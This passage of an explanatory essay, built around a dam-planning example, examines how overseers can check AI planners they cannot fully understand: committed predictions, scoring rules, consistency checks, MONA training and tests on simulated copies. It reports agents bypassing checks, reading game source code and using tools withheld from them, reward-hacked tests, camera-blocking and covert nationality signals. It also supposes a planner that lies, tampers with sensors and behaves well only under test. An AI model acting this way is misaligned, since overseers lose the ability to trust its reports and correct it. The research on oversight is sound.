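Bowkis and colleagues also argue that current methods of this kind can't reliably combine pieces of evidence that depend on one another. The planner's 40 storms could be dependent in this way. Suppose they fell in ten winters, and all 12 heavy inflows came in three very wet ones. Storms in the same winter fall on the same wet ground, so it may be safer to count three bad winters out of ten than 12 bad storms out of 40. The confidence interval then widens from 17–47% to about 7–65%, and it no longer rules out holding the water.

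Every storm in the archive is still accurately recorded, so a critic that challenged the records one at a time would find nothing wrong. It would have to challenge how the planner added them up. The auditor would then have to understand why 12 storms can count as only three pieces of evidence, and Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 that judges might not follow this kind of probabilistic reasoning.

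## Can the predictions be tested before the plan is finished?

The auditor can test predictions during the plan if the planner writes them down before anyone acts and the operator carries out the plan in stages. The auditor can then compare each prediction with what happens and halt the plan when one fails, without understanding how the planner reached its predictions. A planner that defends a forecast with old records can choose which records to count, but it can't choose the outcome of a storm that hasn't arrived.

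For a gradual release from the reservoir, the procedure could run like this:

1. The auditor names the quantities the planner must predict, such as the water level, the flow downstream and the seepage under the dam. A planner that chose them itself could pick ones that never change.
2. The planner commits to a range for each quantity at the end of each stage, in a record it can't edit later.
3. The operator carries out one stage, such as opening the outlet a quarter of the way for two hours.
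4. The auditor checks the readings. If they all fall within the planner's ranges, the operator starts the next stage. Otherwise the operator stops, and the planner has to revise its model.

Some experimental robots already test predictions while carrying out a plan. The planner in *EMPIRIC* (2026) specifies the expected result of each movement. If it predicts that two blocks are glued together and they separate when the robot lifts them, the sequence stops. The planner can then change its plan, gather more information or edit its model. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a system that keeps executing its plan while its predictions match what happens, and replans when they don't.

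The most useful stages to test are those where the planner's and auditor's models disagree. Both predict that opening the spillway will lower the water, so a falling level wouldn't show which model is right. A small test flow with a seepage gauge under the channel might, because the planner predicts more seepage and the auditor predicts no change. Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026), in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, measured the benefit of choosing tests this way. Their program had to work out which of 108 candidate rules governed a simulated software project. When it always took the action that best divided the remaining candidates, it needed 11.2 steps on average. When it acted at random, it needed 14.7 steps and never identified two of the five hidden rules within the limit, because it rarely reached the conditions where those rules mattered.

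Suppose the planner has warned the auditor about the foundations, and the auditor thinks the warning has a 20% chance of being right. They then value opening the spillway at 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × (−40) = −1.6, so they would rather hold the water, which they value at 4.5. If a test flow lowers the value of the outcome by 1 point and reliably reveals any damage, they can open the spillway after a clean result and hold the water after a bad one. That plan is worth 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 4.5 − 1 = 6.3 to them, which is more than 4.5, so the test is worth running. Here the test would reveal the damage, and the auditor would hold the water, because a test flow can't correct their estimate of the storm.

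### Scoring a forecast of 30%

A single storm can't refute a forecast of 30%, so the auditor has to score such forecasts over many storms. A *scoring rule* gives a forecaster points according to the probability they stated and what then happened. The rule is *proper* if a forecaster expects the most points by stating what they really believe. The best-known one goes back to the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. In a form where higher is better, it is

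score = 1 − (x − q)²,

where q is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For a forecaster who believes the probability is p, the expected score is 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)², which is highest when q = p. A planner that believes in a 30% chance of heavy inflow expects 0.79 points for saying 30% and 0.7275 for saying 5%. Under the similar-looking rule 1 − |x − q|, it would expect 0.58 for saying 30% and 0.70 for saying 0%, so it would do best by denying the risk altogether.

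The coding agent in *ANTE* (2026) forecasts the result of its next check before running it. It also labels whether it is committing to the forecast, because rewarding accuracy alone would encourage it to guess when it can't know the answer.

The auditor also wants to know whose forecasts to use. Each heavy inflow multiplies the odds in favour of the planner's 30% over the auditor's 5% by 0.30/0.05 = 6, and each light inflow multiplies them by 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74. If heavy inflow really comes in 30% of storms, the logarithm of the odds grows on average by

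0.3 × ln 6 + 0.7 × ln(0.70/0.95) ≈ 0.32 per storm.

The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so nine or ten storms are enough on average to reach odds of 20 to 1. If three storms out of ten bring heavy inflow, the odds reach about 25 to 1. But there is a 38% chance that two or fewer will, and then the odds are at most about 3 to 1. To have a better than 90% chance of reaching 20 to 1, the auditor needs about 30 storms, and more if storms with heavy inflow cluster in wet winters. Forecasters have come to trust AI hurricane models through records of this kind.

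There is no such record for the spillway. The first full opening would show who was right, but only by damaging the dam.

### World models written as programs

Many of the 2026 experiments with committed predictions used the games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark released that March. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and gets no instructions, so it has to discover the rules, the goal and what its actions do. The score, relative human action efficiency, compares how many actions the player uses with how many people needed on their first attempt. A player that takes twice as many actions as people did on a level gets a quarter of the points.

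In several game-playing systems, the AI writes its world model as a program that takes the current screen and an action and returns the next screen. It replays its past actions through the program and fixes the program where the predictions were wrong. It then searches for a plan inside the program, without using moves in the real game. As it plays the plan, it compares each new screen with the predicted one. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes an early version. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) and *Kepler* (Wu, 2026) describe others.

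| System | What happens when a prediction fails | Score on the 25 public games |
|---|---|---|
| Rodionov's first agent | The program that carries out the plan stops and saves the mismatch | 58.12 with GPT-5.5, 41.29 with GPT-5.4 |
| Schema (Zeng and colleagues) | The system discards the remaining actions and shows the AI what happened | 99.2 with Claude Fable 5 |
| Tycho (Lehmann and colleagues) | The system stops offering the next step of the plan | 100.00 with GPT-5.6 Sol and with Claude Opus 5 |
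| Kepler (Wu) | The system cancels the rest of the plan | 100.00 with Claude Opus 5, 95.97 with GPT-5.6 Sol |

The scores don't show how much the halting contributed, because the systems used different models and procedures. The best evidence comes from Zeng and colleagues, who removed one part of Schema at a time and had Claude Opus 4.8 play the ten hardest games. The full system scored 72.9%. Removing the check during play lowered the score to 52.4%, the largest drop from removing any part. In one game, the AI assumed it could reuse a refuelling station. Without the check, it played on for 42 actions after the first failed prediction, went back to the empty station and ran out of energy.

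A second study, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026), compared four versions of a simpler agent. The version that replayed past observations to check its program came first in all four main settings, sometimes narrowly, and used the most resources. But a newer model at its highest effort, with only a written description of each game, finished every level in 41% fewer actions than people. The prompts never mentioned the program that halts a failed plan, so the study tests checking against past observations more than it tests halting.

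Rodionov and Wu, the two authors who describe their systems' loopholes in detail, each found several. The AI in Rodionov's first system could send actions straight to the game without using the program that checks them. In earlier versions, some agents recovered a game's name and tried to look it up on the web, or started a second copy of the game to practise on. Rodionov discarded those results and closed the gaps. In Wu's system, Kepler, if the world model crashes or predicts nothing, the action goes ahead with a warning. One agent found the source code of the game it was playing, read all 2,172 lines and scored 100 without modelling the game. It made no wrong predictions, and Wu had already cited the run as evidence that the system worked. A clean rerun scored 46.91.

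Wu also tried to measure what Kepler added by giving six agents a stripped-down version. All six found the missing tools elsewhere on the computer and used them, so Wu withdrew the comparison and says the system's contribution remains unmeasured. He adds that an ordinary coding agent scored 96.2 with an 11-line prompt written by someone else. The high scores came after developers had worked with the same 25 public games, so the scores don't show how well the methods would do on new ones.

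Lehmann and colleagues found that a more accurate model didn't guarantee better play. They compared ways of maintaining the program with Claude Opus 4.8. When the system repaired the program automatically after every failed check, its predictions matched 88.1% of the graded screen changes and it scored 83.07. When the AI decided for itself when to ask for repairs, the predictions matched only 16.2%, but the score was 88.49. Each version played each game once, and the gap in scores is small enough that a different mix of games might reverse it, but a program that predicts every movement on the screen can still be wrong about how to win.

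In the three versions that used a program, Lehmann and colleagues could check 22 moves that ended in defeat, and the programs had predicted none of those defeats. This may be partly because a player avoids the losses it foresees, so most of its actual losses are unexpected. Similarly, an honest planner for a dam won't propose a plan that it expects to cause damage, so any damage will tend to come from something missing from its model.

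### Planning through an unchecked model

Planning with an inaccurate world model can be worse than planning without one. Schwoebel and colleagues tested this in their simulated software project, where a planner chose actions for 12 steps, earning points for finished work and losing points for bugs and accumulated shortcuts. One planner looked ahead using an AI-written program that had passed automatic checks. Another used a language model to predict the result of each action.

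| How the planner chose its actions | Score |
|---|---|
| Looking ahead with the true rules | 7.5 |
| Looking ahead with the checked program | 7.5 |
| A simple rule of thumb, with no model | 5.0 |
| Random actions | 3.8 |
| Looking ahead with the language model's predictions | 0.0 |

Schwoebel and colleagues caution that their software treated any language model reply in an unusable format as a prediction that nothing would change, so the zero reflects both wrong predictions and unreadable replies. The language model was also so slow that its planner looked two steps ahead instead of three. In a separate comparison, they trained five statistical models on 10,000 recorded steps each, and two also led the planner to negative scores (−2.6 and −7.4), which unreadable replies can't explain.

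The program also had to pass only modest checks: it had to run, keep certain quantities within their declared limits and, optionally, survive criticism from a second AI. A program that consistently follows a wrong rule would pass. The checked program did well here because it matched the true rules, which the researchers had given the AI in writing.

### Steps that nobody can undo

A dam can't be restarted after a failed prediction the way a game can. Zhu and Cai (2026) reviewed agents that act on software, websites, robots and laboratory equipment in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*. They found that methods for verifying what an agent did and recovering from its mistakes were often incomplete or tested only in settings that could be reset.

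Halting also works only if the plan can be stopped safely. If the operator closes the spillway after an hour because the seepage is too high, the water may already have washed out part of the foundations, and the reservoir is an hour closer to overflowing. Small stages help only if the damage grows gradually. If the ground starts to move only above a certain flow, the plan will pass every stage below that flow and fail at the next one.

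It is better to test an irreversible step before taking it. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) introduces BlackSwan, a procedure for AI assistants that act in a user's apps. Before an action that would change anything, the assistant states what the action should achieve and lists specific ways it could be wrong. It then looks for evidence of each, using only steps that change nothing. For example, an assistant splitting a dinner bill might confirm the total and the guest list but miss a message from a guest who cancelled. If its list of possible errors included "someone on the guest list did not come", it would look for that message.

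Oh and colleagues fix the list of suspicions before the search begins, because an assistant that invents them as it goes tends to raise only those it can easily dismiss. On the hardest tasks in their main benchmark, BlackSwan succeeded 84.7% of the time, against 69.8% for the best rival method, which looks for evidence that an action is right. If no harmless step can settle a suspicion, BlackSwan lets the action go ahead. That may be a reasonable default for sending a message, but at the reservoir it would mean opening the spillway because nobody had time to drill. An auditor facing an irreversible step should instead block it until the suspicion is settled.

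### Failures too rare to sample

A long run of correct predictions can miss a rare danger. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) examines AI-written programs for playing board games. In one game, a special rule decided only 2.5% of randomly played games but about half of competently played ones. A program without that rule could predict every move in a random sample correctly and was more than 98% accurate on positions a good player reached, but it won only 40.4% of its games against an opponent with the full rules. When both players had the full rules, each won about half.

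Aguilar Martín's formula for the expected harm is

harm = (cost of missing the rule) × (1 − r)^N,

where r is the chance that one random trial involves the rule and N is the number of trials. At the dam, if one routine operation in a thousand used the spillway, 40 operations would miss the danger 96% of the time, and even a thousand would miss it 37% of the time. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) adds that when the sample has missed the rule, no score based only on that sample can distinguish the faulty model from a correct one.

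The remedy is to test the situations the plan will lead to. Aguilar Martín constructed another game to demonstrate this, in which a faulty program passed 8,156 checks without an error and then lost every game. Replacing one of the 2,000 random test games with a game by a strong, trusted player exposed four errors, and the program failed the test. The reservoir auditor could likewise spend their time testing the spillway, but they have no trusted player to show them which other parts of the dam to test.

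### Predictions about plans that nobody carries out

If the auditor rejects a plan, nobody finds out what would have happened. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) gives the example of a car turning left at a junction. Other drivers respond differently depending on whether it waits, creeps forward or accelerates, so a system that accurately predicts the results of its chosen actions may still be wrong about the alternatives.

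A dishonest planner can exploit this. Suppose it wants to keep the water in the reservoir and claims that releasing any would flood a village. If the auditor then keeps the water in, nobody tests the claim. The planner can lie this way about every plan it dislikes and still have a perfect record on the predictions that are tested.

In 2011, Yiling Chen, Ian Kash and colleagues showed that a decision maker can reward honest predictions about every option only if each option has some chance of being chosen. For example, an operator could carry out a rejected plan one time in 20 and multiply the planner's score for it by 20, which makes the average reward the same as if the operator always carried it out. That would risk little for a brief release on a calm day, but for the spillway it would mean accepting a 5% chance of damaging the dam to keep the planner honest.

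The auditor can still test some of the predictions whatever the operator does, including the planner's inflow forecast and any intermediate claim that someone can inspect, such as the condition of the joint in the channel floor.

### A good record and a false prediction

A proper scoring rule makes honest reporting the best strategy only if the score is the planner's only objective. In the example above, the planner loses 0.0625 points on average by saying 5% instead of 30%. If approval of a plan is worth one point to the planner, and the lie secures approval, the planner gains more by lying.

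Past accuracy doesn't show that a planner will stay honest. Suppose the planner has forecast 40 storms much better than the auditor did. A planner that is always honest would have made the same 40 forecasts as one that is honest until lying benefits it, so the forecasts don't help the auditor tell which kind of planner it has.

The planner may also influence the readings. It could crudely tamper with the sensors. More subtly, if it operates the gates, it could predict that the water will stand at 12 metres and then adjust them until it does. The auditor would learn from this that the planner can control the water level, but nothing about what it knows of the foundations. The auditor learns more from predictions of quantities the planner can't control, such as the inflow from upstream.

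### Passing a test without knowing anything

In 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that a forecaster who knows nothing can pass a test of *calibration* by choosing forecasts partly at random. A forecaster passes this test if heavy inflow follows about 30% of the forecasts that gave it a 30% chance, about 60% of the forecasts that gave it a 60% chance, and so on.

Alvaro Sandroni extended the result in 2003 to every test that ends after a fixed number of predictions and is likely to pass a planner that states the true probabilities. If such a planner will pass the auditor's test at least 95% of the time, whatever the true probabilities are, then a planner with no knowledge of storms can also pass at least 95% of the time, whatever the weather.

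The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and an imaginary opponent who chooses the weather:

1. Suppose the opponent settles on some probabilities for the storms, and the forecaster knows them. The forecaster can report them and pass at least 95% of the time, because the test is fair.
2. The forecaster therefore has a good reply to every strategy the opponent could use.
3. By the minimax theorem, a basic result about two-player games, the forecaster then has one randomised strategy that does at least as well against all of the opponent's strategies. They can use it without knowing which one they face.

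The theorem guarantees that such a strategy exists, but the strategy may be hard to find. Lance Fortnow and Vohra later described tests that an uninformed forecaster could pass only by solving problems that computer scientists believe are intractable. In 2008, Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni extended the result to tests with no fixed end, as long as the verdict at any point depends only on predictions up to that point. A test that can reject a forecaster after finitely many observations can therefore escape the result only if it also considers the forecaster's predictions about events that have not yet been observed.

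The auditor can more easily escape by comparing rival forecasters. In 2008, Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, and separately Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart, showed that tests can tell an informed forecaster from an uninformed one when both make predictions about the same events. The reason is visible in the odds from the storm example. If the planner's 30% is correct, each storm multiplies the odds in favour of the auditor's 5% by an average of

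0.3 × (0.05/0.30) + 0.7 × (0.95/0.70) = 0.05 + 0.95 = 1.

The sum comes to 1 whatever figure the rival states, so a rival can't expect to gain on a forecaster who states the true probabilities. Against such a forecaster, the chance that the rival *ever* leads by 20 to 1 is at most one in 20, however the rival randomises and however long the auditor keeps watching. The auditor's model is therefore useful even though it is worse than the planner's, because the planner's forecasts can be compared with it. But the winner may just be the better of two bad forecasters, and the comparison covers only events that someone eventually observes.

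### Contradictions among predictions that nobody can score

An auditor can find some errors in the planner's predictions before any outcome is known. Suppose the auditor asks the planner three questions in separate sessions, so that it can't adjust one answer to fit another. The planner puts the chance that the joint in the spillway has cracked at 60%, the chance of damage if the joint has cracked at 80%, and the chance of damage overall at 10%. The first two answers imply that the overall chance is at least 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%, so the auditor knows, without opening the spillway, that at least one answer is wrong.

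Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr used such *consistency checks* in 2023 on systems that people can't easily grade. A leading chess program sometimes gave very different evaluations of a position and its mirror image, although the two are equivalent, so the checkers could find mistakes without being better at chess than the program. Paleka and other colleagues later applied the idea to AI forecasters and measured how much a trader could win by exploiting their contradictions. Forecasters with fewer contradictions also tended to be more accurate, so the checks can give an indication of accuracy before the outcomes are known.

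An auditor can look for contradictions between models as well as within one. Schwoebel and colleagues had an AI write several programs for the same simulated world and compared each program's predictions with the majority's. Across 900 comparisons, disagreement with the majority identified every error and raised no false alarms. They warn that this check would fail if every program misread the same ambiguous rule.

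Predictions can also easily be consistent without being right. The reservoir auditor believes that the joint is sound, the ground under it is solid and the spillway will work as designed. These beliefs are consistent with each other, so a planner that repeated them would pass every consistency check, even if they were false.

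## When should an auditor approve a plan they do not understand?

In a 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, Paul Christiano described an AI that wants to build a particle accelerator in a certain way and defends the design with an argument about physics that its overseers can't understand. They can approve the design and see whether it works, or they can refuse because they don't understand it, in which case they permanently give up many things the AI could do for them.

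The reservoir operator would face the same choice if the planner's release were a schedule of 300 gate movements. They couldn't tell whether the schedule would lower the water gently or send a flood down the valley. If they refused it, they would hold the water, and if the planner was right, that would leave them 18 points worse off (−23 instead of −5).

Refusing a plan has a bigger downside when others don't refuse. Christiano said that competitive pressure is in some sense the only reason there is a problem, because nobody can go slowly with AI while others hurry. He then guessed that the problem might still be a third as large without competition, since most people want the benefits soon.

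### Plans close to what the auditor expects

The planner could avoid the dilemma by proposing only plans that make sense to the auditor. Researchers in automated planning call this *explicable planning*. It is the reverse of model reconciliation, because the planner changes the plan to fit the human's model. A rescue robot might clear the rubble from the corridor its commander expects it to use, even though a detour would be quicker.

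One way to set this up is to have the planner minimise

(value given up, by the planner's model) + w × (shortfall from the best plan, by the auditor's model),

where w is the weight on meeting the auditor's expectations. The auditor's favourite plan is the spillway at 8, so the release, which they value at −5, falls 13 points short of it.

| Plan | Value given up | Shortfall in the auditor's model | The planner proposes it when w is |
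|---|---|---|---|
| Release water now | 0 | 13 | below 1.9 |
| Hold the water | 18 | 3.5 | between 1.9 and 4.9 |
| Open the old spillway | 35 | 0 | above 4.9 |

A planner that gives enough weight to seeming sensible will therefore damage the dam. The rescue robot loses only a few minutes by taking the route its commander expects, because the commander's error makes a slow route look normal, whereas the reservoir auditor's error makes a harmful plan look normal. Explicable planning also hides the disagreement, since an auditor who always gets the plan they expected has no reason to ask about the foundations.

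### Training a planner to stay within its overseer's foresight

Developers can build a similar restriction into training. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method for AI agents that act over many steps. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step with the rewards that come after it:

credit for a step = its own reward + the expected rewards of all later steps.

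MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's opinion:

credit for a step = its own reward + the overseer's approval of that step.

The overseer looks ahead and judges how useful the step will be, but must not use what actually happened afterwards.

Suppose developers reward a reservoir planner for storing water without setting off the seepage gauge. In May it recalibrates the gauge to read low, and in June it opens the spillway. The two steps together earn a high reward, though neither earns much alone. Ordinary training passes June's reward back to the step in May, so the planner learns the trick. Under MONA, recalibrating the gauge earns only what the overseer thinks a recalibration is worth. The overseer doesn't have to detect the trick, because training doesn't reward the May step for what it leads to in June.

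Farquhar and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, gave ordinary training and MONA the same rewards in three tasks:

| Task | What ordinary training taught | What MONA taught |
|---|---|---|
| Write ten tests for a program, then write the program | Correct but trivial tests that bad programs could pass | Tests that led to better programs |
| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Summaries that secretly signalled nationality | Decisions that didn't depend on nationality |
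| Push one box into a hole while a camera watches | Block the camera with one box, then push both in | Push one box in |

In the programming task, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote both the tests and the programs. A second copy of the model graded the tests for correctness but not coverage, so the agent could write tests that were easier to pass. Over ten training runs with each method, the agents trained the ordinary way earned higher rewards but scored lower on thorough held-out tests.

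For the loans, the researchers built data in which an applicant's finances indicated the right decision 70% of the time and nationality always did. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The ordinary agent almost never triggered it. It described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one, and its later decision followed the tone. MONA's agent did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the ordinary agent still avoided mentioning it. They suspect that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training.

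The clearest figures come from a version of the camera task with a small neural network. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, took them from result files that Farquhar and colleagues had released. The ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time. MONA's agent never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. These are the original team's data, so they are not an independent replication.

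The overseer has to base approval on foresight, not on observed results. Farquhar and colleagues also tried approving each loan summary according to how well a frozen copy of the model made decisions from it. The agent soon learned to signal the applicant's nationality through the summary's tone, and the frozen copy detected it. An auditor who tests a plan's predictions as it unfolds can still use the results to halt the plan. But if developers also use those results to train the planner, they again reward it for tricks that take many steps.

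### What the planner gives up

In the programming and loan tasks, MONA's agents earned less training reward, but this was an improvement because the reward they missed would have come from cheating. MONA's drawback appears when the reward is right but the overseer is short-sighted. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played a move against Lee Sedol that top players first thought was a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer who thought it was a blunder would have disapproved, and Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would have had great difficulty learning it.

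Farquhar and colleagues also prove that MONA can do better than copying an expert. If the overseer's approval of each step equals the value of that step followed by the expert's usual play, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert from every position. If the approval reflects perfect foresight, the agent does as well as any agent could. How much performance MONA loses therefore depends on the overseer. Overseers make their judgements during training, so Farquhar and colleagues suggest they could take a long time over them or even commission research. But relying on a powerful forecaster is risky. In the loan task, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden signal, correctly forecast a high reward and so lead the overseer to approve the trick.

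Heath tested MONA with an imperfect overseer, replacing exact approval with models that had learned to recognise intended and cheating behaviour from examples. In the best run, the agent never cheated but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence about how much MONA reduces performance, because Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, while the original experiment used about a million. It is also weak evidence about safety, since an agent that mostly fails at a task has few chances to cheat at it.

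At the reservoir, MONA would stop the trick with the gauge but not the damage to the foundations, because opening the spillway is a single step that the auditor approves of. Farquhar and colleagues say their method doesn't help against bad single steps, and they advise developers to make each step small enough for the overseer to judge. They also recommended against using MONA on the AI systems of early 2025, whose tricks people could still usually notice and correct.

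### Trusting an agent with every problem or with one

An auditor who approves a plan they don't understand is in effect letting the planner decide. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) examine when it is rational to delegate to an agent that knows more but may have different goals. People often delegate this way, for example to financial advisers whose fees they would rather not pay.

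The authors, who include the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein, start with an agent that shares the auditor's values and differs only in its beliefs. The auditor should let it decide *every* possible problem only if they totally trust it, which means that

E[X | the agent expects X to be at least t] ≥ t

for every quantity X and every number t. Whenever the auditor learns that the agent expects a plan to be worth at least 50, they must then expect at least 50 themselves. Levinstein and others proved this in 2021.

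If the agent's values may also differ from the auditor's, the condition is stricter. Herrmann and colleagues prove that an auditor who would hand over any problem from a sufficiently rich set must, after learning the agent's beliefs and goals, share its preference between any two actions. A reservoir planner that ignores repair bills fails this test if that makes it rank even one pair of plans differently from the auditor.

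Handing over a narrower set of problems requires much less. In their example, a woman thinks the chance of rain is 50% and will have to accept or refuse a bet that pays $1 if it rains, at a price she doesn't yet know. Her agent is underconfident, since it always rains when the agent puts the chance at 60% and never when it puts it at 40%. Whatever the price, she does at least as well on average by letting the agent choose. At 50 cents, it buys the bet only when rain is coming. At 90 cents, it refuses even when rain is coming. She would buy if she knew its forecast, but on her own she would have refused too.

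An agent's knowledge doesn't always make up for its bias. In another example, Alice can open a box that holds −5, 3 or 8 with equal chances. Always opening it earns her 2 on average. Bob knows one value that isn't in the box, but his own payoff from opening it is either 4 higher or 3 lower than hers, with equal chances. If she lets him decide whether to open it, she averages 23/12, or about 1.92, so she does slightly better deciding for herself.

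The agent may also have options that the auditor lacks, which Herrmann and colleagues call its *reach*. Suppose Alice faces one of three boxes at random and Bob, who now shares her beliefs and values, faces one of those three or two better ones. His choices average 1.9 and hers about 0.67, so she would gain from delegating even if he charged her a fee of 1. Reach can also make things worse, because it gives the agent more ways to do harm. A planner that can coordinate 300 gate movements could manage a storm better than any operator, but it could also flood the valley in ways no operator would think of.

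All of this starts from the auditor's own beliefs about the agent. It shows an auditor how to act on a given degree of confidence in the planner, but not where that confidence should come from.

### How confident the operator has to be

The operator with the 300 gate movements can work out how much confidence they need. If the planner is honest and right, following it gains 18 points. If it is dishonest, assume the worst, that the schedule floods the valley and costs 100. The operator would then have done better to trust their own forecast and hold the water, which they value at 4.5, so following the planner loses 104.5. If p is the probability that the planner is honest and right, following it is better when

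p × 18 > (1 − p) × 104.5, that is, when p > 104.5/122.5, or about 85%.

An operator who looked only at worst-case values would never approve, however much evidence they had. One who is 90% confident expects to gain 0.9 × 18 − 0.1 × 104.5 = 5.75 by approving. That is enough to approve this schedule, but less than the 18 that an operator with total trust would expect.

Honest mistakes matter much less than dishonesty here. If the true chance of heavy inflow were 5%, an honest planner's release would leave the operator 9.5 points worse off than holding. A 10% chance of such a mistake lowers the tolerable chance of dishonesty only from 14.7% to 12.4%.

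The threshold also depends on the planner's own forecast, because that determines how bad holding the water would be if the planner is honest:

| Chance of heavy inflow, according to the planner | Gain from following an honest planner | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7 | 94% |
| 30% | 18 | 85% |
| 100% | 95 | 52% |

This gives a dishonest planner a reason to exaggerate. If it claims that disaster is certain unless the operator acts, the operator needs only 52% confidence in the planner to approve the plan, instead of 85%. The operator should therefore respond to an alarming forecast by looking for independent evidence of the storm, and should trust the planner less if nobody else can find any.

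### Judging an agency by its effort

Governments have long had to rule on proposals from people who know more than they do. In the United States, courts and a White House office review regulations that specialised agencies write. The reviewers can block a regulation, but they can't write a better one, and they often can't tell whether the science behind it is sound. They can, however, see how much work the agency did on things they understand, such as hearings, replies to objections and cost-benefit tables.

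*Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight* (Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson, 2007) analyses this as a game. An agency decides whether to propose a regulation and how much visible and hidden effort to spend on it. The overseer sees only the visible effort, infers how much hidden effort an agency in that position would add, and approves the regulation if it expects it to improve on the status quo.

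For example, suppose quality is 4√v + 4√h, where v is visible effort and h is hidden effort. The agency wants to maximize quality minus half the square of its total effort, (v + h)²/2, and the overseer wants quality to be at least 8.66.

| | Visible effort | Hidden effort | Quality | Quality minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overseer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 8.00 | 6.00 |
| The overseer sees only visible effort | 1.86 | 0.64 | 8.66 | 5.53 |
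| The overseer sees all effort | 1.17 | 1.17 | 8.66 | 5.91 |

Oversight raises the quality of regulation, but the agency puts too much effort into what the overseer can see and too little into the rest. The same total effort, evenly divided, would have raised quality to 8.94. Oversight also prevents some good proposals. An agency that valued the existing situation at 5.7 would regulate without an overseer but not with one, even though both the agency and the overseer would have preferred the regulation it could have made if all its effort had been visible. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson therefore conclude that such agencies have no motive to hide their work, and that better-trained overseers and easier disclosure help more than rules that force agencies to disclose.

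The reservoir auditor could apply the same logic and trust a planner that submits a long flood study. But the auditor should then expect planners to submit longer studies and do less of the work the auditor can't judge. A planner might run another thousand simulations of the water level and spend less effort examining the rock under the spillway.

The comparison with AI breaks down when the planner is dishonest, which is when the auditor most needs it. In the model, visible effort is informative because effort is a burden to the agency and the agency also wants a good regulation, so it wouldn't work hard on a proposal it expected to be useless. An AI can write a thousand pages of justification with almost no effort, and a dishonest planner would write them for a harmful schedule as readily as for a good one. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson note that their analysis fits less well when an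 agency mainly pursues goals that the overseer finds objectionable.

They do study a milder disagreement, in which society shares the overseer's view of regulation and also bears the burden of the agency's effort. A veto then never does better than the better of two cruder policies, leaving the agency alone or banning the regulation. The overseer approves as soon as a regulation is barely better than none, and by then the burden of the effort outweighs the improvement.

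The wider economic literature on *principals*, who delegate tasks, and *agents*, who carry them out, has a similar gap. Most of its models assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take and reasons at least as well as the agent. For example, the principal may not know whether the engineer inspected the spillway, but does know that spillways can fail. Economists also rely on wages, contracts and courts to make agents act as principals want, and it is unclear what would do this for an AI that can be copied and is not paid.

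### Evidence from copies

Copying also lets the auditor run a test that no reviewer of a government agency can. They can put the same planner in charge of a hundred simulated dams, wipe its memory each time and see what it does when it would benefit from lying. If a dishonest planner would lie in 5% of such cases, then over a hundred runs the auditor would catch it more than 99% of the time. This is better evidence than a good track record on real storms, because a planner waiting for a chance to lie would also have a good record.

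Suppose the operator initially thinks the planner is as likely to be honest as not. To reach 85% confidence that it is honest, they need evidence at least 5.8 times as likely from an honest planner as from a dishonest one. A hundred clean runs are about 170 times as likely from an honest planner, which is more than enough if the planner can't tell a simulated dam from a real one. But if there is a 20% chance that a dishonest planner can tell and behaves well whenever it's in a simulation, the ratio falls to about 4.9. The operator is then only 83% confident, and even a million clean runs wouldn't raise that to 85%.

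In the 80,000 Hours interview, Christiano hoped to use copies differently, through what he called iterative amplification. At the start of training, a person is smarter than the AI and can supervise it. Later, the person supervises each new version with the help of several copies of the current one. If this works, the person and copies together are always smarter than the AI they are training, and they may never have to judge a design they can't understand. By the end, though, the person contributes very little, and the operator's confidence depends on every round having kept the AI honest. If each of ten rounds independently has a 98% chance of doing so, the chance that all of them do is about 82%, which again isn't quite enough.

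The operator who cannot get above 82% or 83% confidence can still change the plan so that they need less. Suppose they carry out the gate schedule in short stages and halt it when the river below the dam rises faster than the planner predicted. If that reliably limits the worst outcome to −20, they lose 24.5 points instead of 104.5 if the planner is dishonest, and they need to be only 58% confident to approve the schedule without understanding it. They cannot use this safeguard when the plan is to open the spillway fully.
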